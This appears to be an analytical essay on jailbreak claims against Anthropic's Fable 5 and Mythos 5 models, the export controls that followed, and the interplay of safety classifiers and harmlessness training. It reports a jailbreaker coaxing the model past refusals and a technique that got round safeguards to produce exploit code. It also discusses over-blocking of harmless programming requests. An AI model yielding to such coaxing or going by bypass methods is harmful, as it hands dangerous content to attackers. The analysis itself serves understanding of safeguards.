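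Pliny the Liberator, a well-known jailbreaker, claimed to have broken Fable 5 shortly after its release. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, he published screenshots of answers about hacking, chemistry and explosives. Anthropic denied that he had jailbroken its safety systems. It said he had coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, a long-standing limitation of nearly all language models, but that the classifiers were still working. It also said that some of the answers came from another model and the rest contained only general public information.

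Coaxing answers from a model after it refuses is usually called a jailbreak, even if the answers aren't very useful. Anthropic defines the term more narrowly, counting only meaningful help with a high-risk activity. That definition makes sense for deciding how urgently to respond, but it also lets a company say its safeguards didn't fail when its harmlessness training did. Anthropic's review of recent usage found no evidence that anyone had obtained truly dangerous content, though a review can miss whatever the company's detectors miss.

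The Amazon report that led to Anthropic's draft severity scale also led the US government to impose export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June. Fable 5 had found software vulnerabilities and, in one case, written code showing how to exploit one. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as an escalation in the use of export controls because it required Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals. The order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States. Anthropic could not immediately check nationality reliably, so it suspended both models for everyone.

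Anthropic argued that the bypass was minor. It found that Claude Opus 4.8 and other less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration. In its view, the technique had unblocked only work within the safety margin, which is mostly routine defence.

That comparison is good evidence about the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report but weaker evidence about the technique, because a method that reveals easy flaws in one test might reveal harder ones in another. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no capabilities unique to Mythos, and that government researchers who tested the old and new safeguards considered them "extraordinarily strong". But the researchers' judgement is reported by Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in getting its product back on sale.

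On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected US organisations. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company that day, citing "significant progress" in their negotiations. The controls ended on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. RANE's *Anthropic to Restore Access to Fable 5 AI Model* (2026) notes that some routine coding and debugging tasks would now fall back to the less capable Opus 4.8.

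That fallback came from a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also flags more harmless programming requests, adding to a margin that had been wide since launch. If Anthropic is right that older models could do the same work, the classifier prevented little harm and made the product worse for programmers. The result would still have some value if the technique could have led to something more serious. Either way, the episode shows how outside pressure can push a company to block more than its own risk assessment justifies.

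### The work left for harmlessness training

Classifiers cover only the subjects their developers choose. Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers leave out fraud, scams and the theft of cryptocurrency wallets, although Anthropic says separate classifiers block some of the activities outside their scope. The model's training remains the main protection against abuse, prejudice and the many smaller harms that don't justify their own classifier. Training also enables the model to give a tactful or partly helpful answer when neither full help nor a block is the right response.

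When a classifier sends a request on a dangerous subject to another model, the result is only as safe as that model's training and safeguards. If Fable 5's classifiers block a request, Opus 4.8 answers it instead, and how much help the user gets then depends on Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 is less capable, which limits the damage, but it could find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report.

Training can also stop some requests that a classifier misses. In Anthropic's replayed attacks, training alone stopped only about an eighth of the harmful answers, and the classifiers stopped nearly all of the rest. Training should work better against people who don't try to hide what they want. Refusing their requests leaves the classifiers and human reviewers with fewer cases, and a larger share of those will come from people deliberately trying to evade the safeguards.

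Open-weight models depend on training far more than closed models do, because their users can leave out the other safeguards. If someone is willing to retrain an open-weight model, only knowledge it never learned will be hard to get from it.
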